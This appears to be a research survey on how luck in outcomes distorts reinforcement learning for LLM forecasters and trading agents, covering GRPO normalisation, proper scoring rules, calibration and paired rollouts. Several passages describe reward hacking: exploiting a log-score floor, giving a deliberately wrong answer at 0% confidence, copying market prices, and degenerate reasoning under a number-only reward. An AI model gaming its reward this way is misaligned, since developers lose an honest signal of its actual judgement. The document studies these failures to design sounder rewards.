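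A chance outcome then becomes a fixed label, which the policy can memorise if it can tell one date from another. Company names and recent news in the prompts make the dates easy to tell apart. A policy that could not distinguish them would have to find a rule that worked across many dates, and the luck of individual dates would partly cancel out.

Fixed random labels can do much more damage than fresh random rewards. Zhu and Kang gave each mathematics problem a random answer, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match it. Accuracy fell to 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. They stopped training after two passes through the data because pilot runs had collapsed by then. The same base model had improved when Shao and colleagues decided each response's reward by a coin toss. Market returns are a milder case than Zhu and Kang's labels because a return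 contains a little information about the decision, while the labels contained none about the right answer.

Levy's (2026) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, provides a closer analogue to forecasting. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on school-level word problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first version learned from the true answers. For the second, Levy replaced each answer with a single random draw of 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. A problem with the answer 60 thus had a 60% chance of getting the label 100. The third version was rewarded only for using the right format.

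Levy ran the experiment twice with different random draws. In one run, the model trained on single outcomes performed more like the model with true answers, and in the other it performed more like the one rewarded for format alone. Two runs of a small model are too few to establish how often such training fails, but they show that whether a model learns much can depend on the particular random draws in its data set, even when the draws are fair and the scoring is exact.

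The simplest precaution is to use each result once. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* presented its forecasting questions in chronological order and never repeated one, because on later passes the model overfitted severely and, in the paper's words, "learns the future". This keeps the luck in a question's result from accumulating over repeated updates, but it limits the training data. To continue training beyond the original 10,000 questions, the researchers generated another 100,000 automatically, but a developer working with daily market prices cannot generate more history.

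### Learning only from winners

Selection can make luck look like skill even when every result is new. Suppose a policy with no skill picks eight shares whose returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8%. On average, the largest of the eight returns is about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best pick shows a return of about 11.4% even though its expected future return is zero.

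GRPO would give the best of eight skill-less picks an average advantage of about +1.58, which strongly reinforces a lucky guess. But it would give the worst pick −1.58, and over many fresh draws each share would be best and worst equally often, so the effects would cancel. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model to imitate only the best pick in each group, the losses that would have cancelled the luck never enter training. The model also learns to favour volatile shares. With a standard deviation of 16%, the best of eight skill-less picks comes out at about +22.8%, and a larger standard deviation raises that figure, so volatile shares will supply more of the winners in a mixed group even though they are no better on average.

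In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed that more data does not solve this problem. They studied agents that learn from recorded attempts which action usually came before a given reward. Decision Transformer, a well-known example, predicts the next action from the current situation and a target reward. To get good performance, the user sets a high target, and the model imitates the attempts that reached it.

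Their simplest test is a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded data contain in equal numbers. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The remaining action is also a gamble, but it never earns exactly 1. Among the attempts that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble and won. An agent that copies those attempts will gamble a third of the time, and its average reward will be

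$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The agent's target was 1, which it could have reached every time. Even infinitely many recorded attempts would not change the proportions, because the selected data would still exclude the failed gambles. A method that averaged all the results of each action would value the gamble at −2.5 and reject it.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent that imitates selected attempts can reliably reach the result it selects for only if selection leaves the behaviour of the environment unchanged. Selecting winning gambles violates this condition, because the gamble always wins in the selected data. Their remedy, ESPER, clusters recorded attempts by what the agent did, independently of luck, then replaces each attempt's reward with its cluster's average. Winning and losing gambles then get the same label, close to −2.5.

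Decision Transformer's best average on the gambling task was −0.02, while ESPER's was 1.0, the maximum. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against a partly random opponent (0.99 versus 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57). These tasks suit the method because the same behaviour recurs many times with different luck, so a cluster's average is a good estimate of its expected reward. A decision to buy one company's shares on one date has only one recorded result, so a cluster would have to combine it with decisions that are merely similar.

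### Giving competing rollouts the same luck

A developer who controls the simulator can remove some of the luck from each comparison by exposing all the rollouts in a group to the same random events. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested this method on a language model that does office tasks, such as cancelling an order or issuing a refund, using software tools that sometimes fail. In ordinary training, each of the eight rollouts for a task has its own random tool failures, so one can outscore another merely because its tools worked. In paired training, all eight share one schedule of failures. The schedule ties each random draw to a specific event, such as the second attempt to look up a given order, so rollouts that make the same request get the same draw even if their earlier steps differed. Each group gets a new schedule, which prevents the policy from memorising one.

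Sakib measures how much there is to remove with the luck share, the fraction of the variance in reward that the environment's random draws explain:

$$\lambda = \frac{V_{\text{env}}}{V_{\text{env}} + V_{\text{pol}}}.$$

To estimate the luck share $\lambda$, Sakib froze the policy and ran each task eight times under each of eight schedules. $V_{\text{env}}$ is the variance of the average reward across schedules, and $V_{\text{pol}}$ is the variance among rollouts with the same schedule. When two rollouts have separate schedules, the difference between their rewards has a variance of $2(V_{\text{env}} + V_{\text{pol}})$. Sharing a schedule removes a fraction $\lambda$ of this variance, leaving $2V_{\text{pol}}$. If the luck share is 0.35, pairing removes 35% of the variance, and unpaired training would need 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as many comparisons to match it.

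The benefit is clearest with grading errors. Suppose a grader marks 10% of successes as failures, independently for each rollout. When all eight rollouts in a group succeed, there is a 57% chance that their rewards differ. If only one is marked as a failure, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. In Sakib's training runs, rewards differed in 2,080 of 3,726 fully successful groups without pairing. They differed in none of the 3,989 with pairing, because the marks in each group were either all right or all wrong, so the advantages were zero. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of real rule-based checkers are already partly shared, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight rollouts for the same prompt, although the difficulty of the prompt may explain some of that.

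But less noisy reward comparisons don't guarantee a steadier update. Sakib gives a counterexample with two equally likely actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, and the same 10% grading error. For groups of eight, pairing lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026 to 0.0058, a factor of 2.2. Without pairing, errors remove a few successes from a group and the rest still show which action is better. With pairing, a single error removes every success in the group, so the update is either full strength or zero. When successful rollouts all push the parameters in the same direction, as in this example, losing a whole group at once does more harm than the false contrasts that pairing prevents. The reverse is true when they push in different directions.

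To find out which applied to a real model, Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B for 100 steps with and without pairing, using three random seeds for each comparison. Tool calls failed 25% of the time. The luck share started between 0.33 and 0.38 and rose to between 0.44 and 0.53 by the end of training. Under tool failures, models trained with pairing completed 66.8% of the test tasks, and those trained without it completed 61.8%. The average difference was +5.1 percentage points, with differences of +4.0, +1.0 and +10.2 for the individual seeds.

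Sakib had also registered criteria for success before all but one of the runs, and the results did not meet the main ones. Pairing had to improve success, averaged over the whole of training, by at least 0.03 on average and by some amount for every seed. Under tool failures the average gain was 0.037, but success fell by 0.002 for one seed. Under grading errors the average gain was only 0.003 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.033). Pairing did steady the updates at all eight saved versions of the model that Sakib examined, by 21% to 30% for grading errors and 40% to 63% for tool failures.

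The evidence for the mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that pairing improves learning. Three seeds is a small sample, and Sakib found that repeating one run on different hardware changed its average success by 0.05, more than the gain from pairing in either experiment. Pairing also produced more groups with identical rewards, from which the policy learns nothing. Under tool failures, slightly over half of the paired groups had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of the unpaired groups. This can happen when a schedule is so severe that all eight rollouts fail or so easy that they all succeed.

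### What a shared market history cancels

Rollouts that trade on the same historical date are already paired, because they all face the same prices. This removes only part of their luck. Write the return of share $i$ as $r_i = a_i + m + e_i$, where $a_i$ is the return that a well-informed investor could have expected beyond the market's, $m$ is the movement of the whole market, and $e_i$ is the share's own luck, such as an unexpected lawsuit or takeover bid. If each rollout buys one share, subtracting the group's mean leaves

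$$r_i - \bar r = (a_i - \bar a) + (e_i - \bar e).$$

When GRPO compares rollouts from the same date, the market's movement cancels out, at least for shares that respond to it equally. Each share's own luck remains, because rollouts that bought different shares have different values of $e_i$. If the reward is the return in excess of an index, it already excludes the market's movement, so sharing a date brings little further benefit. Two rollouts that bought the same share have the same luck, but they also earn the same return, so comparing them teaches the policy nothing.

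We can estimate the size of the remainder from the earlier example of eight picks made without skill. Suppose their 8% standard deviation combines 4% from the market and about 6.9% from each stock's own luck. (Variances add, so 16 + 48 = 64.) If the policy spreads its picks over many stocks, the luck share is 16/64, or 25%. The other 75% comes from the stocks' own luck, but Sakib's definition counts it as part of $V_{\text{pol}}$, which includes everything that varies between rollouts on the same schedule, including how their choices interact with chance. Sakib warns that $V_{\text{pol}}$ is "not pure skill". After pairing, the best of the eight picks still beats the group's average by about 9.9 percentage points.

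A low luck share in a market therefore does not show that the reward measures good judgement. A simulator could expose the problem by running the same eight picks under many sets of company news. The historical record contains only one set, so the stock hit by a lawsuit is hit by it every time the picks are replayed.

Grouping still matters, because a group that mixed dates would bring the market's movement back into the comparison. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found signs of a similar problem when they applied GRPO to five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body run. They grouped whatever episodes were running in parallel, and smaller groups did better than larger ones. They suggest this is because the groups mixed unrelated episodes.

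They also compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a network called a critic to predict reward. PPO did substantially better on every task except pole balancing, which is short. A critic can in principle also help with luck, because it revises its prediction after each event. If a tool fails halfway through a task, the critic lowers its prediction and PPO judges the remaining steps against it, while GRPO gives every step the same score. These experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because control tasks like these involve little chance. A critic trained on one market history could also memorise the chance events in that history.

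### Lessons written after bad luck

Chance can influence an agent's later decisions without changing the model's parameters. Many agents now write a short lesson after each run and read it before the next, so a single result can affect many later choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons pass the effects of chance on to later runs. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

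In the main condition, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which then failed with a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from this run using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. This session could also see the full log, including the failure, so the lesson gave it no new evidence about either tool. By design, the better tool would remain the better choice after one more failure.

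Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also 0.4% when the lesson was written after a success. When models read the original lesson after a successful run, the rate was 0.2%. The failure and the lesson each had little effect alone, but together they made models choose the worse tool more often. In some cases the lesson recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the model applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

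Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 treated the failure as a statistician would, calling it "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Some of the switching was defensible. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lessons raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the increase was about 18 points. Without the statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken, so avoiding the tool is not clearly a mistake. The 4-point increase is therefore the better estimate of pure error, although the two halves used different tasks.

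Good luck had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. In the gambling task, lucky successes caused all the harm, but the agents there had no record of the failed gambles. Nakayashiki's models could see from the log that the tool often failed.

Nakayashiki reduced the problem by adding three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, which told the model to judge the decision by what was known before the result. The rate of bad choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another version, which used the same instruction after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%, although Mistral Large 4 barely improved. The experiment covers one lesson read once, and it does not show how often agents in real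 use meet such situations or whether the effect grows as lessons accumulate.

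## Rewarding probability forecasts

In forecasting, unlike in trading, the policy can report how uncertain it is. Each outcome is still partly luck, but the designer can choose a reward that is highest, on average, when the policy reports its actual probability estimate.

### Scoring the stated probability

A right-or-wrong reward treats an honest probability the same as any other on the same side of 50%. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the policy earns 1 if its forecast is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise. Forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all earn 0.7 on average. Some rewards that depend on the stated probability are worse because they favor exaggeration. If the policy earns the probability it gave to the actual outcome, an honest forecast of 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70.

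The Brier score solves this problem. It is the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

$$E[-(q-y)^2] = -p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The forecast appears only in the term $-(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so only the honest forecast maximizes the expected reward. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, comes from the randomness of the outcome. Even the correct forecast for a fair coin toss, 0.5, gets a Brier score of 0.25, so Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of questions.

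Another strictly proper score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is infinite, so developers often set a floor. *AlphaBet* shows that the floor creates a small loophole. With a floor of 0.1%, a forecast of zero is penalized no more than a forecast of 0.1% if the event happens, and scores slightly higher if it does not. A policy would therefore do best to round very small chances down to zero.

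To measure calibration separately, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of those events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. An error of 0.05 means an average gap of 5 percentage points.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but not useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell wet days from dry ones. AUROC measures this ability to discriminate. It is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, and it ranges from 0.5 for a forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of event apart to 1 for one who always can. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

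### Why GRPO favours overconfidence

Under a strictly proper score, honest forecasts do best only on average. For any single outcome, the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, whichever matches the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and two rollouts forecast 0.70 and 0.95. The 0.95 forecast scores better when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, but it scores worse by a larger margin when the event doesn't happen.

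| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.70 | −0.0900 | −0.4900 | −0.2100 |
| Brier reward for 0.95 | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.2725 |
| Advantage of 0.95, mean subtracted | +0.044 | −0.206 | −0.031 |
| Advantage of 0.95, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean preserves the size of the differences between rewards, so the overconfident forecast has a negative advantage on average. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this information. With two rollouts, the higher-scoring one always gets +1 and the other −1, so training in effect favors the forecast that scores higher more often. The forecast of 0.95 then has an average advantage of +0.4, and the honest forecast has −0.4.

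Bereket and Leskovec derive the general result in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Let $r(q,1)$ be the reward for forecast $q$ if the event happens and $r(q,0)$ the reward if it does not. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the policy's average rewards in those two cases. The true advantage of a forecast is

$$A(q) = p\,[r(q,1)-\mu_1] + (1-p)\,[r(q,0)-\mu_0].$$

With a group of $G$ rollouts, subtracting the mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times this quantity on average, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. Standard GRPO gives approximately

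$$A_{\text{GRPO}}(q) \approx p\,\frac{r(q,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + (1-p)\,\frac{r(q,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0+\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards in the two cases. If the policy spreads its forecasts evenly from 0 to 1, these are equal and the distortion disappears. Once the forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$. The division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from it.

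*AlphaBet* shows that, in large groups, the distorted update is equivalent to an undistorted one aimed at a different probability, $\tilde p$. If the forecasts cluster tightly around a value $m$ and $\epsilon$ is negligible, its formula reduces to the following for both the Brier and the logarithmic score:

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If a policy already gives the correct forecast of 70%, the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, so training pushes the forecast towards 84%. When the forecast reaches 84%, the target moves to about 93%. For any true probability above 50%, the target is higher than the current forecast, so the forecast keeps rising towards 100%. If the true probability is below 50%, the forecast falls towards zero in the same way.

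### Tests of the standard-deviation bias

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on simulated questions whose true probabilities they knew. They divided 10,000 yes-or-no questions among 20 categories, each with its own chance of a yes, and trained a minimal model to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to 99% if the true probability was above 50% and to 1% if it was below.

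Its calibration error was 0.239, as we would expect from a forecaster who is always 99% sure but right 75.1% of the time. Without the division, the error was 0.002. PPO, which uses a learned baseline, had an error of 0.005. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the mean of the others, had an error of 0.002. All four methods put the same share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

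They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of an experiment in which biologists used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells and measured the effect on the activity of other genes. Each prompt gave the model the name of one gene and a list of 15 others that together characterise a pattern of cell activity. The model had to output a probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the first gene would strongly affect that pattern.

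On genes held out of training, standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.29, compared with at most 0.04 for the other three methods. It was also slightly worse at ranking likely effects above unlikely ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.72. Its validation reward had begun to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late stage as the others to see where its forecasts would end up. Stopping training sooner would probably have produced a better model.

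The CRISPR task also involves less chance than most forecasts of world events. Each result averaged measurements from many cells, and the data set left out borderline effects. This may be why the models stayed well calibrated after about 15 passes through the same results, although repeated passes caused severe overfitting in other forecasting work.

*AlphaBet* reports a more recent test on real events, many with more than two possible outcomes. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. With the logarithmic score as the reward, the model scored 0.779 after training with the division and 0.687 after training without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore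 appears to have made the model's forecasts worse.

A second pair, trained on the Brier score, showed a similar gap, 0.763 compared with 0.673. Invalid answers, which received the worst possible score, explain roughly half of this gap. They do not explain the gap in the first pair, where both models rarely gave invalid answers. The division did not significantly change how often the model's top prediction was correct in either pair.

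### An early test on prediction markets

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues tested outcome rewards on real events by training a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the negative Brier score as its reward. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability forecast. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained it on 10,000 questions in a single pass, in chronological order. All forecasts on the 1,265 test questions came after the last training question had been settled.

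The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without the division. Extreme forecasts can be justified, since some questions are nearly settled when the policy sees them, but the standard GRPO model also gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 to uncertain events. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it generated reasoning that put the chance at "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000.

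The model trained without the division also switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence in some responses and wrote ungrammatical fragments in others. The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so the text before it can deteriorate without lowering the reward as long as the number stays good. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations, then trained on the larger set, which also included automatically generated questions. Gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were at the extremes.

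The table compares the final models with the alternatives on the test set. ReMax is another training algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
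| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model closed about 39% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. It did significantly better than o1, a much larger model, but part of that lead may come from combining seven forecasts, which usually helps by itself. The GRPO model's lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

The trained models' forecasts may still have contained information that market prices did not reflect. In a simulation of buying one share per question, with one cent added to each price for costs, the ReMax model's forecasts earned a profit of $52 on purchases of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions with market probabilities between 40% and 60%.

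Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this approach and whose proprietary software generated the extra questions. Their commercial interest makes results from other groups more important.

### Learning from each day's events

The Polymarket model learned from past events and from headlines that the researchers had chosen. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents on events that had not yet happened and let them search the web for evidence. At 20:00 each day, the system gave an agent about 500 yes-or-no questions due to be settled the next day, on subjects such as the highest temperature in a city. The agent attempted each question four times. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the results, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the policy with GRPO.

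This arrangement provides new random outcomes every day, so the policy cannot memorise a fixed set. It also cannot find the answer in advance, because the answer does not exist yet. The reward depends only on the outcome, whereas some other live systems score the agent's reasoning against a rubric.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and Brier scores and calibration errors fell. The trained agents also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they were trained only on yes-or-no questions.

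The falling calibration error is surprising if Han and colleagues used standard GRPO, and they do not report removing the division. Training may have been too short for the bias to dominate. About 36% of questions had no available result when the system looked for one, so eight days would have provided only about 2,600 usable outcomes. The starting models may also have been so badly calibrated that even a biased update helped at first.

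The system discarded questions with missing results, which could introduce a bias. If websites are quicker to report that something has happened than that it has not, too many of the remaining questions will have positive outcomes, and a policy that learned from them would give probabilities that are too high. The questions were due within a day, which limits this problem but does not rule it out.

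The agents could also visit prediction markets and betting sites during their searches. A market's price is often an excellent forecast, so training on the Brier score may have taught the agents partly to find and copy prices. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the goal. A user who wants the best available probability loses nothing, but a developer who wants a model to analyse evidence could mistake better searching for better judgement.

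### When the policy also chooses the answer

In the examples so far, the question specifies the event and the policy supplies only a probability. In other tasks, the policy chooses an answer and then states its confidence in it. If the Brier score were the only reward in these tasks, the policy could exploit it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would get a perfect score every time.

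Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is $c-(q-c)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$E[c-(q-c)^2] = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

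The second term is zero when the policy reports its confidence honestly, and the first term grows with the answer's chance of being correct. The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly.

The logarithmic score would not work in this formula, because its penalties are unbounded. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would earn zero. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever the policy's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

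Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. A model rewarded only for correct answers reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals its failure rate, as it would if the model always reported 100% confidence. RLCR cut the error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. On six other question sets, the average calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 for the untrained model.

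In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to future events. They trained Qwen3 models on questions generated from daily news, without giving the models a list of possible answers. Their reward also combines a bonus for a correct answer with a Brier-style score for the stated confidence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in such training in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they asked three models to state their confidence in answers to mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses gave a value below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a policy produces. If a policy states 95% in 99 of every 100 responses, it rarely produces a response of 40% that could be rewarded, even when 40% would earn more.

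The mathematics shows the same problem. If the policy states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient that makes this value more or less likely is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating that value and $\bar u$ is the policy's overall average. A value with a probability of 1% therefore receives at most a hundredth of the push that its advantage would otherwise justify.

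Wang and colleagues found that the calibration error fell during RLCR training but the AUROC did not rise. The model had lowered its typical confidence without learning which answers deserved less confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems, however, RLCR's AUROC was 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained model. RLCR can therefore improve a model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even if the bunching of confidence values limits that ability.

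Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of correct responses to that question and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the target is 80% for a correct response and 30% for a wrong one. The training data include equal numbers of responses for each target value.

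Starting RLCR from this model lowered the calibration error on the mathematics problems from 14.5% to 8.6% and raised the AUROC to 86.3%. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the calibration error fell from 31.2% to 18.2%. Four other training methods also improved.

This recipe does not transfer directly to forecasting. Fifty attempts at a mathematics problem give an estimate of how often the model solves it, but fifty forecasts of one election are all scored against the same result, so the share that is correct mostly reflects how much the forecasts agree. The target would also depend partly on luck in how that election turned out. A forecasting version would need to estimate success rates across many similar events.

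### When outcome rewards can teach forecasting

Outcome rewards can teach a model to forecast if the scoring rule is strictly proper, the training algorithm preserves the rule's incentives, and the training data covers many separate events whose results the model could not have known. The model must also have useful evidence and be able to interpret it.

Levy trained small Qwen models on settled questions and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up giving every question a 50% chance, which guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributed this to single outcomes being too noisy for training at this scale.

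In October 2026, Levy added a note saying that the experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakened the results for outcome-based training. The division pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it does not readily explain the collapse. It may explain more of the word-problem experiment, in which Levy trained a model on random draws of 0 or 100 instead of the true answers. In repeated runs, about 65% of that model's answers matched the true answers, compared with about 67.5% for a model rewarded only for format and 75% for one trained on the true answers. The division would have pushed an answer of 60 towards 100, so the lower accuracy may not be due to chance alone.

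Levy also tried using Polymarket prices instead of outcomes as the target. The same forecast on a given question then always gets the same reward, so luck no longer affects the reward. After a single training pass through 512 questions, Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But a policy trained to match prices also learns the market's errors, and this method works only for questions people have already traded on.

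Training on outcomes has worked with a larger model and better evidence. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using Brier rewards and omitting the division. Mantic also tried the logarithmic score, but training was less stable, possibly because that score is unbounded.

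The test used unseen questions from a forecasting tournament in the second quarter of 2025, a period the training questions also covered. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% every time, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so a good base rate accounts for almost half of the final score. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

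The quality of the questions also matters. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 account of the project by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training directly on questions generated from the news made performance worse. Training helped only after the researchers carefully selected the questions.

A developer can also create more training tasks from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates. *AlphaBet* turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks this way. Tasks for the same event share an outcome, and therefore the same luck, but each has different evidence. Training on all of them, without the division, improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Using one date per event, with the same number of updates, improved it only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the result.

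To find out what the model had learned, the researchers saved the articles it retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models. The articles retrieved after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. It was still better by 0.035 when neither model saw any articles, so much of the improvement came from setting more sensible probabilities rather than from finding or interpreting evidence.

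The trained model was still less accurate than the market. Before training, the model typically gave the actual outcome about 48% of the probability that Polymarket traders gave it on the same date. After training, that share was about 67%.

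## Why market returns make a weak reward

A trading reward is usually the profit from a position. That profit can come from good analysis, but also from a rising market, a risk that has not yet caused a loss, a flaw in the simulator or an illegal trade. Averaging over more trades reduces the effect of luck but does not remove these other sources of profit. Expected future return is also too narrow a goal, because a client cares how much risk a policy takes and whether its trades are legal.

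### Returns that need no analysis

Some forces, which investors call factors, move many shares at once. One is the market as a whole. Another is momentum, the tendency of shares that did well over the past year to keep doing well for some months. If interest rates are zero, a simple model of share $i$'s return is

$$r_i = a_i + \beta_i m + h_i f + e_i.$$

Here $m$ is the market's return and $f$ is the return on momentum, measured as recent winners minus recent losers. The numbers $\beta_i$ and $h_i$ give the share's exposure to each. As before, $a_i$ is the part that analysis can find and $e_i$ is the share's own luck. Subtracting the index gives the excess return:

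$$r_i - m = a_i + (\beta_i - 1)m + h_i f + e_i.$$

Subtracting the index return removes the market's effect only if $\beta_i$ is exactly 1, and it does not remove momentum's effect. For example, a share with $\beta_i$ = 1.5, $h_i$ = 0.5 and nothing for analysis to find beats the index by 3 percentage points on average in a fortnight when the market rises 4% and momentum earns 2%. In a long rising market, a policy can collect such rewards by always buying volatile recent winners, without reading any company news.

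GRPO's comparison of rollouts from the same date does not solve this, because the rollouts that chose the shares most exposed to the factor still score above the group's mean. The policy can also learn a short rule, such as buying whatever has risen, instead of memorising one history. Such a rule works across many companies and dates for as long as the factor keeps earning positive returns.

Investors also mistake good returns for skill when they judge human managers. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) found that common factors in stock returns and fund expenses explained almost all of the persistence in US mutual funds' returns. Funds that had done well tended to do well again largely because they happened to hold the previous year's winning shares.

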